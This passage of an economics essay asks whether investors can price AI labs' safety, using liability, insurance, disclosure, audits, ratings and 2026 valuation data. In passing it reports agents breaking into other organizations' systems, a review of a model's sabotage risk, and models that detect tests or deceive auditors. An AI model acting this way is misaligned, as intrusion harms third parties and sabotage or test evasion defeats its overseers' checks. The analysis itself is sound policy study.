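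The experiment imposed liability through rules that made it impossible to provide too little, not through lawsuits, so its result on liability is weak evidence about lawsuits. The closest equivalent for AI labs would be a safety standard that no lab could evade. Real liability comes after the harm, and Dulleck and colleagues point out that it requires an outcome a court can verify.

### Making the lab pay

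Liability could still partly replace observation, because a lab that pays for the harm it causes has its own reason to take care. Suppose lawsuits by outsiders raised the shareholders' loss from an incident from 50 to 100. Care would then be worth 8 to the company instead of 4. Owners would have a reason to take care, even if investors couldn't see it, as long as they sold less than 62.5% of the company, compared with 25% before. Owners who sold everything would leave the lawsuits to the new shareholders, so liability would not change their behavior.

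Liability gives too little reason to take care to a lab that is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that might build a nuclear plant capable of billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on making it safe.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes companies pay only if they took too little care, than under strict liability, which makes them pay whenever they cause harm. Suppose liability for an incident would bankrupt a lab. Under strict liability, taking care costs 3 and cuts the chance of bankruptcy by 8 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only for a lab worth more than 37.5. Under negligence, the same care removes the whole 10% risk, so it is worthwhile for any lab worth more than 30. However,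 *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that strict liability leads to more care if precautions cost money, rather than effort as in Shavell's model.

A negligence rule also requires the court to judge how careful the lab was, which investors cannot do. But a court can demand internal records and question staff, and it has to judge only one past incident, which is easier than predicting the next one.

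Another proposal is to punish labs more heavily for small accidents that suggest a risk of much larger ones. Trout discusses a version by Gabriel Weil, in which courts would award punitive damages for harms correlated with uninsurable disasters. This would give labs a reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for. Trout objects that courts would struggle to estimate the correlations and that labs might decide that investing in good lawyers is safer than investing in precautions. Such damages could also discourage labs from searching for their own near misses.

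### What an insurance premium could reveal

Insurance could give investors a visible price for a risk they cannot observe. Suppose an insurer can judge how careful a lab is and offers to cover the shareholders' entire loss of 50. If we ignore the insurer's own costs, it would charge the careful lab 1 and the careless lab 5. Investors who knew nothing about AI could then value the labs correctly at 99 and 95. They would have reason to trust the insurer's judgment, because the insurer loses money if it charges a careless lab too little.

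An insurer that cannot tell which labs are careful has the same problem as the investors. If it thinks half of all labs are careful, it will charge every lab 3. A careful lab would then overpay by 2, and may decide not to insure. An insured lab can also drop its precautions without paying more, so insurance may make it less careful. Shavell expects insurers in this position to sell only partial cover, which leaves the customer with some reason to avoid accidents.

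Some precautions are easier for insurers to judge than others. Shavell suggests that an insurer may be able to check safety devices cheaply, but would find it harder to judge how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant. By the same logic, an insurer could more easily confirm that an AI lab has installed a filter against dangerous requests than find out how closely staff monitor internal models.

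Tomei and colleagues argue that insurance would make safetywashing less attractive. They point out that owners of commercial buildings responded to higher premiums by installing new roofs and making other improvements. Cyber insurers also reduce premiums for companies with good security and refuse to cover some with poor security. In both cases, the insurer can check much of what it rewards customers for improving.

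Labs may not want enough insurance to protect the public. Suppose an incident would cause outsiders 1,000 of harm and the careful lab has assets of 100. Full cover would cost the lab 20. Without insurance, it would expect to lose only 2, because it could lose no more than its assets. So 18 of the 20 would pay for harm that the victims would otherwise bear.

Compulsory insurance could correct this. The careless lab would have to pay a premium of 100, its entire value, but could cut the premium by 80 if it spent 3 on care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules improve care if insurers can observe it but weaken the incentive for care if they cannot. The rules may also shut out companies that cannot afford the cover but whose work would have benefited society.

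The American government once charged nuclear plant operators for protection against very large claims, and based the fee on each plant's maximum power output. Trout points out that the fee gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely once they had chosen a size.

Under Trout's own plan, the government would survey experts, including the developers, about the risk of particular disasters. To encourage honesty, it would reward answers that were more common than respondents had predicted. It could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, so that developers couldn't lower their own fees by understating the risk. The experts would estimate the risk of a model trained with a given amount of computing power, so two labs with models of the same size might pay similar fees even if one was much more careful.

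Insurers can also pass risks on to investors by issuing catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Tomei and colleagues suggest that large AI accidents may lead to a market in such bonds. If each bond covered a single lab, the public could estimate that lab's risk directly from the bond's yield. In the worked example, buyers who knew the risks would demand roughly 2 percentage points above a safe return for the careful lab and 11 for the careless one. But to price the bonds this way, buyers would need the information about the labs that shareholders lack today.

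### Insurers pull back

In 2026, insurers were mostly trying to avoid AI risks rather than price them. In January, the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording much of the industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). By July, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes said more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

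The wording is broad. It defines generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text and code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley wrote its own exclusion and labeled it "absolute". Cyber or property policies may still cover some losses that involve AI. Some insurers have also begun to offer explicit AI cover, although exclusions are more common, according to Fenwick's *End Silent AI*.

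InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* explains that insurers say they cannot price a risk with almost no history of losses. That history will build up slowly at frontier labs. Five careful labs, each with a 2% risk of a serious incident per period, would together have one every ten periods on average. Even then, an insurer would learn more about the industry than about any one lab, for the same reason that it can learn so little from a clean record. Audits might supply some of the missing information.

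Some obstacles would remain even with more data. A car insurer can pay for crashes out of many other drivers' premiums because most drivers don't crash on the same day. But many companies build on the same few AI models, and Tomei and colleagues warn that a flaw in one could cause failures across several industries at once. They add that courts have not yet settled important questions about who is liable for harm from AI.

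The exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, so they are weak evidence of how insurers view any particular lab. An insurer that excludes all generative AI treats careful and careless developers alike, so investors cannot use the exclusion to tell them apart.

The AI Underwriting Company is trying to build the missing market by developing insurance standards for AI agents, according to Ralston in *How profits can drive AI safety*. Ralston's venture fund has invested in the company and stands to gain if the idea succeeds. Ralston still doubts that profit alone can deal with the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human existence.

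The exclusions could also push some of the risk back to the labs, because a business that can't insure against a model's mistakes has more reason to ask the developer to cover them. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers had already promised to cover customers' losses without limit in order to keep up sales. Such a promise gives a lab a stronger reason to take care, since it has to pay for more of the harm it causes. But the lab can only cover the losses it can afford, and its shareholders take on a larger risk that they still cannot see.

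## Disclosure, audits and ratings

A careful lab that can prove its care to investors does not need an insurer to vouch for it. Economists have shown that if sellers can prove the quality of what they sell at no cost, nearly all of them will do so, even if no law requires it.

### When silence counts against a lab

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in which a seller can hide evidence but cannot fake it, and buyers know that the seller has it. Suppose labs' values are spread evenly from 95 to 99, and each lab can prove its own value. If all the labs kept quiet, investors would pay the average, 97. Labs worth more than 97 would do better to publish their evidence, leaving only labs worth 95 to 97 silent. Investors would then pay 96 for a silent lab, so labs worth more than 96 would publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only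 the worst lab has nothing to gain by publishing.

Unraveling would solve the lemons problem in the two-lab example, because owners who took care would prove it and get the full price. But real companies keep many secrets, and the conditions for unraveling often aren't met.

One reason is that disclosure can be expensive. A lab that explains how it guards its model weights helps thieves and lets competitors copy its methods. Brundage and colleagues note that labs already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. If publishing costs a lab 0.5, labs worth less than 96 stay silent, because investors pay 95.5 for a silent lab and these labs would net less than that by disclosing. At a cost of 2 or more, no lab publishes anything. The limit is lower in the two-lab example, where owners who pay for care can afford to spend at most 1 on proving it.

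Investors may also doubt that a silent lab has any evidence to show. Ronald Dye analyzed this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some honest companies have nothing to report, a company with bad news can hide among them. Suppose half of all labs are careful, and any lab, careful or careless, has only some chance of having solid evidence about its safety. Careful labs with evidence publish it and sell for 99, while all other labs stay silent.

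| Chance that a lab has evidence | Chance that a silent lab is careful | Price of a silent lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 97 |
| 20% | 44% | 96.8 |
| 60% | 29% | 96.1 |
| 90% | 9% | 95.4 |
| 100% | 0% | 95 |

Dye's objection probably applies to AI labs more than to most companies. Anthropic has said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so a lab that publishes no clear result may not have one. A careless lab with an alarming result can therefore claim that its tests were inconclusive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators register each test's questions and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. They propose this mainly to prevent bias, but it would also make a missing result easier to notice.

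Unraveling also fails for anything nobody can prove. No lab can prove how much risk remains after its precautions, so investors learn nothing from a lab's silence about it. They can draw conclusions only from silence about things the lab could have shown, such as whether it ran a particular test or how many people monitor its internal models.

Finally, unraveling requires buyers to notice when a seller withholds information and to treat that as a bad sign. Studies reviewed in *When Life Gives You AI* show that sellers often bury bad news or make information needlessly complicated. Makers of healthy foods, for example, tend to put nutrition labels on their products voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy foods often do not. Mandatory labels still changed what people bought, so many shoppers had apparently not been treating a missing label as a bad sign.

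AI labs have also been slow to disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, surveys companies for its safety ratings. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the institute rated eight companies in December 2025 and counted it as progress that five leading ones had taken part in the survey for the first time. If silence had hurt these companies much, they would probably have answered sooner. But survey answers are hard to check, so a careful lab could not have proved much by answering.

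### How sharp an audit must be

An auditor can sometimes establish what a lab cannot prove by itself. Suppose every lab undergoes an audit that it either passes or fails, and investors see only the result. Owners gain from taking care because it makes them more likely to pass:

gain from care = (pass rate with care − pass rate without care) × (price after a pass − price after a fail).

The difference in price cannot exceed 4, because even an investor who is certain which labs are careful values a careful lab only 4 more than a careless one. Since care costs 3, careful labs must pass at least 75 percentage points more often than careless ones for the higher expected price to cover that cost.

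| Careful labs that pass | Careless labs that pass | Difference in points | Most that owners can gain from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 50% | 40 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 15% | 75 | 3 |
| 95% | 5% | 90 | 3.6 |

The first two rows are the safety tests from the section on credence goods. Care costs 3, and even the second test would return at most 1.6 of that, so the test could help investors tell labs apart without persuading any owner to take care.

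Dye's model gives the same threshold, because evidence that only careful labs can produce works like an audit that careless labs never pass. Owners will pay for care only if they have at least a 75% chance of obtaining the evidence.

Even 75 points may not be enough, because the difference in price shrinks when investors already have a firm opinion. If they expect nearly every lab to take care, they will attribute a failed audit to bad luck. With the audit in the last row, if half of all labs are careful, investors are 95% confident that a lab that passes is careful and 5% confident that one that fails is, so prices differ by 3.6 and care earns the owners 3.24. If 90% of labs are careful, a lab that fails still has about a 32% chance of being careful, so prices differ by only 2.7, care earns 2.4, and owners would rather skip it. This audit can support care at no more than about 77% of labs.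 To support care at every lab, careful labs would have to pass every time.

Several weaker tests combined can distinguish careful labs from careless ones well. Suppose a lab takes the 90%-versus-50% test six times and needs five passes. Careful labs then succeed about 89% of the time and careless ones 11%, a difference of 78 points. But this assumes the tests are independent. They may not be, because a model that can detect one test can probably detect the other five.

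Owners could also increase the penalty for failing an audit by agreeing in a contract to give up 7.5 if their lab fails. Even if careless labs fail only 40 percentage points more often than careful ones, careless owners would expect to lose 3 more, which is enough to cover the cost of care. This resembles the deposit in the previous section, but an audit takes only months, so the money would not have to stay locked up until an incident happened. Careful owners would still fail one time in ten and lose the 7.5.

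### What an auditor could verify

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed audits in which outside experts with access to confidential information check a frontier lab's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They also defined four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness |
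|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system from outside | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
| 2, moderate | Months, with some access to the models' internals, decision records and staff | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
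| 4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain, and the dates for the three higher levels assume that someone invests in the necessary tools. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. One of the first level 1 audits, they say, was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work.

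In the example, a careful lab could gain $4 billion by proving that it is careful with a $1 million audit. If labs hesitate to commission audits, the fee is unlikely to be the reason. They may worry more about leaks or delayed releases, or doubt that investors would pay more for a lab that passed.

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for the hidden-effort problem. Level 1 auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust, while level 2 auditors rerun some of its tests, interview staff and compare written policy with practice. They could confirm that a lab had tested a model as it claimed and followed its own rules before release. A careless lab could hardly fake all of this without committing fraud, so in a level 2 audit of whether labs took their stated precautions, the pass rates of careful and careless labs might differ by more than 75 percentage points. Nobody has yet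 measured those rates.

An audit may not show whether those precautions work. Even at level 3, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to remain uncertain about unknown weaknesses in the best available methods of aligning models. An auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic left certain exercises out of Mythos 5's training, but not how much harm the omission would do. Investors should therefore treat a good audit as evidence of the developer's effort.

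Auditors can also misjudge a company even when they are right about what they examined. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a lab whose public product is well controlled while a riskier internal model runs with fewer restrictions. A lab may also change a filter or connect a model to a new tool after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when something important changes.

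Two details of the proposal affect how much investors could learn from it. First, if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors already do. This would restore some of the pressure to disclose that drives unraveling, because an expert would notice the refusal even if investors did not. Second, companies would have a chance to fix problems before the auditors published their conclusions. This makes labs safer, but a lab that was careful all along could get the same report as one that cleaned up during the audit. If the second lab then returns to its old habits, investors will have paid for precautions it no longer takes.

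### Who pays the auditor

Philanthropists and the labs mostly fund the specialist groups that assess AI models. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a lab's business may come to approve whatever it does, even if no single payment depends on the result. In other industries, an auditor may lose its claim to independence if one client provides more than 10 or 15% of its fees. That limit is hard to meet with so few frontier labs. An audit firm with five labs as its only clients, each paying the same fees, would earn 20% of its income from each.

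Alessandro Lizzeri's 1999 paper *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* shows that an honest certifier can still tell buyers very little. The certifier in his model has no competitors, sees quality perfectly and never lies, but can choose how much to reveal.

If labs' values are spread evenly from 95 to 99, a certifier could charge a fee of 1 to publish a lab's exact value. Only labs worth more than 97 would pay, which would bring in an average of 0.5 across all labs, and no other fee for publishing exact values would bring in more. The certifier could instead give every paying lab the same seal of approval. Investors would assume that a lab without the seal was the worst kind and pay 95 for it, while labs with the seal would sell for the average, 97. Every lab would therefore be willing to pay a fee of 2. The certifier would earn four times as much from the seal, even though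 it gives investors no information about which labs are better. Owners would keep 95 whether their lab was good or bad, so they would have no reason to improve it.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn. In that model, buyers know each certifier's rules and can trust it to follow them. When buyers cannot tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, competition can make disclosure worse, because companies can choose the lenient one.

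*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, but factories paid about 24,000, which suggested that some auditors were skipping some measurements.

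The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
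- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

The researchers also checked the auditors' honesty under the old system by having engineers repeat readings at a sample of factories that had kept it. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

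The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems filed fewer false reports under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining it. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories reduced theirs the most.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the 75-point condition. Under the old system, about 56% of the engineers' readings met the limit, against 84% of the auditors'. Even if every clean reading passed, about 65% of dirty ones must have passed too, so the pass rate for clean readings was at most 35 points higher. Under the reformed system, the same calculation gives a difference of up to 86 points. The true differences were probably smaller, since some clean readings may have failed and pollution can change between two visits. Still, changing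 who chose, paid and checked the auditors may have made audits that were far too inaccurate to reward care accurate enough to do so.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. The regulator could also act on the reports by fining factories or cutting off their electricity. About 10% of the factories had lost power or water at least once in the year before the experiment.

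The method would transfer only partly to AI labs. Engineers can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but nobody can remeasure the chance that a model will cause a disaster in this way. A second auditor could still rerun a lab's tests or interview the same staff, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a way to check auditors' work.

There is still no agreed alternative way to pay AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry, but do not choose among them because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers and regulators have the advantage of wanting accurate audits. Investors in the labs would want them too, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

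In December 2026, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If each developer can choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's before the reforms. Auditors will also be scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist safety evaluators, including those in government institutes, had only a few hundred full-time staff. Audits that labs commission in a hurry will probably be closer to level 1 than to level 2.

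Three bills in Congress would go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to establish an evaluation system and give the government power to block dangerous models. A lab whose model failed the evaluation could lose far more than 4, because it might be unable to sell the model at all. The lab would then have a strong reason to take care, even if the evaluation was much less accurate than an audit that affects the lab only through its share price.

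### Ratings and evaluators in late 2026

Outside groups already publish unsolicited ratings of AI labs. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents, test results and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

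In the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, the companies did best at sharing information, where the top grade was B+, and worst at "existential safety", where it was D+. Investors who looked only at the overall grade would therefore give a lab credit for openness, which may be a poor guide to its chance of a disaster. The reviewers warned that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". However, they had to judge the companies mostly on documents, so they may also have relied too much on what companies said.

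The grades were also out of date almost immediately. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the public learned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations' systems. The two highest-ranked companies were the first to disclose such incidents. The ratings may have missed something important, or these companies may have reported their failures first because they are more open.

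Other groups test the models directly. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, but xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for less than $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Investors can use this kind of result because it measures every lab in the same way and in dollars. It also shows why a single grade can mislead. Google DeepMind ranked third of nine in the safety index, yet its model was about as cheap to misuse as the one from xAI, which failed.

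A newer tracker tests how models behave when they act on their own. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that it found large differences between leading models, and that the ones anyone can download did worst. Such tests are hard for a lab to influence, but they cover only the models, not the companies behind them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the index has the opposite limitation, because its scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

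Evaluators can learn about both, but only if the lab lets them inside. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts that could restrict what they published, and they risked losing access to future models if they annoyed the lab. They seldom saw how a company made decisions or used its models internally, and the researchers knew of no outside assessment of a frontier lab's safety culture.

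The independent investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 went much further, but it followed an attack. Investors would learn more if labs gave outsiders that kind of access routinely. When a lab invites investigators only after an incident becomes public, investors learn little about incidents that haven't been disclosed.

Government evaluators depend less on the labs' money. Brundage and colleagues report that testers at the British and American government institutes found problems in some models that the developers fixed before release. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It published more about its methods and findings than most governments did, but still only a limited amount. Investors can read what it publishes, but only the institute and the developers have the full results.

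### What people do with a quality label

Better information helps only if buyers use it well. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei and colleagues tested this with 330 people who made 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or whether a bank should approve a loan. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons. Each correct answer earned about 10 cents.

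Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label. A low score always meant a lemon, but one lemon in three had a high score. A system with a high score had an 88% chance of being good when the pool held three lemons, 67% with six and 25% with nine.

| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Extra coins per ten decisions with the label |
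|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 36 |
| 6 | 67% | 24 |
| 9 | 25% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

The labels helped people choose better AI systems but did not make them use AI more often. Without labels, people learned little from experience, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many.

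Another 30 participants faced nine lemons and had enough information to identify the one good system with certainty. They earned about 91 coins more per ten decisions than people with no information. The good system was right far more often than people usually are at such tasks, but the participants handed over only 58% of their decisions. Perhaps they trusted their own judgment too much or preferred to stay in control.

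The results suggest that a simple, imperfect safety label for AI labs could help investors as long as most labs that carry it are careful. If careless labs can easily earn the label, it stops being useful, and investors may be slow to notice. The experiment provides less evidence about whether labels would make labs safer, because prices were fixed and no seller could respond by improving its system. The participants also spent small sums on something they could judge immediately. Professional investors would be more skilled and have far more at stake, but they might wait years to find out whether a label was right.

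## Do investors pay for AI safety? The evidence from the labs

Investors in AI labs have no reliable safety label, but they do have reputations, ratings and news. If they pay for safety, a lab they consider safer should sell for more than another lab with equally good models, revenue and growth, or a lab's price should move in response to news about its safety alone.

The first test requires more labs than exist. To measure the effect of safety after adjusting for capability, revenue and growth, an analyst would have to estimate four effects and a baseline. With only five labs, those five estimates would fit the prices perfectly, regardless of how investors had set them. The second test requires a price that moves daily, and none of the leading American labs had its own publicly traded shares until November 2026.

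### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's listing is the best evidence so far. On November 18 the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of these, worth about $2 billion, and the rest were new shares. The next day the stock opened at $111.50, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

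The share price then swung widely. It was around $86 on the second day of trading (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*). On November 24 it closed at $81.91 after touching $75.61 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). By December 3 it had climbed to $121, up 46% in five trading days, according to the German market report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). During trading that day, the company was worth nearly $2.2 trillion (ABC Bourse, 2026, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*).

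A company that calls itself safety-focused can clearly raise a great deal of money, but it is much harder to tell whether its focus on safety helped it raise more. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that enterprises may be attracted by its "safety-focused positioning", and that losing this perception could hurt its revenue. If so, customers pay the premium, and even an investor with no interest in safety would pay more for the shares, because investors only have to forecast what customers will do.

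This creates a problem for anyone who measures the premium by comparing labs after adjusting for revenue. Suppose two labs have equally good models and investors value each at 10 times its revenue. The first has revenue of 10 a year, and the second has 10.5 because a few cautious customers chose it for its reputation for safety. Investors therefore value the labs at 100 and 105, and the difference is entirely due to safety. But an analyst who adjusts for revenue will find that both labs sell for the same multiple and conclude that investors pay nothing for safety. Without the adjustment, the analyst will see the difference of 5 but won't know whether it came from the lab's reputation or a better sales team.

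The share of Anthropic's revenue that depends on its reputation for safety is unknown. Shortly before the sale, the company reported revenue at a yearly rate of $81 billion (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). At the offering price, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 18.5 times that revenue. This price is compatible with the reputation being worth about $15 billion to shareholders, if 1% of revenue came from customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, or about $300 billion, if 20% did.

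Anthropic's reputation for safety can't explain most of its recent growth. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue and its number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year were both more than 12 times what they had been a year earlier (Anthropic). It had presented itself as the careful lab for years before that, and during those twelve months it dropped its commitment to pause, so its reputation had, if anything, weakened. That reputation may still have influenced which lab a bank or a hospital picked once it had decided to buy.

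A careless lab with a reputation for safety would win the same contracts as a careful lab with the same reputation, until something went wrong. Customers can judge some aspects of a model's safety, such as whether it lies about its work, but they can't judge the chance of a rare disaster any better than investors can.

The first-day jump of 17% is even weaker evidence about safety. New shares in the United States have risen by an average of about 19% on their first day since 1980, according to the economist Jay Ritter's figures. In a 1986 paper, Kevin Rock explained such jumps with a version of the lemons problem. Well-informed investors buy heavily into good offerings and avoid bad ones, so everyone else ends up with too many shares in the bad ones. To keep these less informed buyers in the market, companies have to sell at a discount. Buyers of Anthropic's shares had gained about $16 billion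 by the end of the first day, counting the extra shares the banks had an option to buy. On Rock's theory, part of that gain came from a discount for hidden quality, but safety is only one of many things investors could not see.

### Labs that sell a promise, and labs that don't

Safe Superintelligence seems to offer a purer test because it had no revenue that could explain its valuation. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said that its only goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure. Investors put in $1 billion that September, at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025, when the company still had nothing to sell, investors put in another $2 billion at a reported $32 billion.

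Safe Superintelligence's investors could hardly have been paying for anything except its founders and its promise of safety. A similar company without that promise would help separate the two, and Thinking Machines Lab comes close. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded it, and in July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released a product. Safe Superintelligence was valued at nearly three times as much, but its co-founder Ilya Sutskever was one of the best-known researchers in the field, so the gap could easily reflect the founders' different research reputations.

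Comparing Safe Superintelligence's valuations at two dates removes that difficulty. The valuation rose more than sixfold between September 2024 and April 2025, while the founders and their promise stayed the same, so the promise does not explain the increase. Investors may have heard about progress in the company's research or become keener on AI.

The identity of the investors also suggests that they were not drawn by safety. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz took part in the 2024 round, a year after its co-founder Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a campaign against technology. The firm later led the investment in Thinking Machines. In both cases it was presumably betting on talented researchers.

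Labs with little reputation for safety have had no obvious trouble raising money. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued the lab at $250 billion, and xAI received a failing grade in that summer's safety index. SpaceX listed at $1.75 trillion in June, although Tangermann (2026) notes in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that SpaceX's rocket business makes a direct comparison with Anthropic difficult.

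OpenAI is a better comparison for Anthropic because the two raised money within seven weeks of each other in early 2026, and both announced how much revenue they were earning at the time.

| Lab and date | Valuation ($ billion) | Revenue at a yearly rate ($ billion) | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 380 | 14 | 27 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 852 | 24 | 36 |
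| Anthropic, November 2026 (offering price) | 1,500 | 81 | 19 |
| Anthropic, December 3, 2026 | 2,200 | 81 | 27 |

Investors paid more per dollar of revenue for OpenAI, even though Anthropic was growing faster and had the stronger reputation for safety. The gap could reflect a safety discount, but it could also reflect other differences: labs count sales through cloud companies differently, OpenAI's largest investors were also its suppliers, and many more people used ChatGPT than Claude. Anthropic's multiple rose from 19 to 27 in about two weeks. (The last row uses the revenue figure from early November, so it may overstate the multiple.) The 4% premium in the worked example would raise a multiple of 27 to about 28, far too small a change to notice among differences this large.

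### News that arrived before there was a price

There was plenty of safety news in the summer and autumn of 2026, but most of it came when no public market could react. OpenAI was private when it disclosed on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and so was Anthropic when Jacob Coxon resigned on September 9 over the risk of extinction. Each lab's official valuation came from a funding round months earlier.

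Some private shares are sold through brokers. However, companies can often block these sales, many buyers get only a stake in a fund that holds the shares, and few of the prices become public. A quote can stay the same for weeks and then change because one employee needed cash. Prediction markets on Anthropic's eventual value moved faster, but the fall of about 4% that Mowshowitz describes followed disappointing revenue figures.

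The shares of listed backers trade every day, but a stake in a lab is only a small part of a large backer's value. Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic, according to the projections in its filing. If bad news cut a $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic by 4%, Amazon's stake would lose about $9 billion. That is less than half a percent of a company worth $2 trillion, and Amazon's shares often move more than that for no obvious reason. SoftBank depends more on its stake in OpenAI, but it also borrows heavily and owns other technology companies, so its shares react strongly to anything that affects AI.

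Two of these events would be hard to interpret even with a perfect price. The Hugging Face break-in embarrassed OpenAI but also showed how capable the company's agents were, so an investor might have raised their estimates of both future revenue and future accidents. Coxon's warning concerned human extinction, which hardly affects the choice between one lab's shares and another's, so investors could have fully believed it and left the price unchanged.

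California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging inadequate safeguards. The suit also meant that OpenAI could face legal costs for something that had already happened. If OpenAI's shares had been listed and had fallen, part of the fall would have reflected those expected costs, and only the rest would have shown that investors now expected more accidents.

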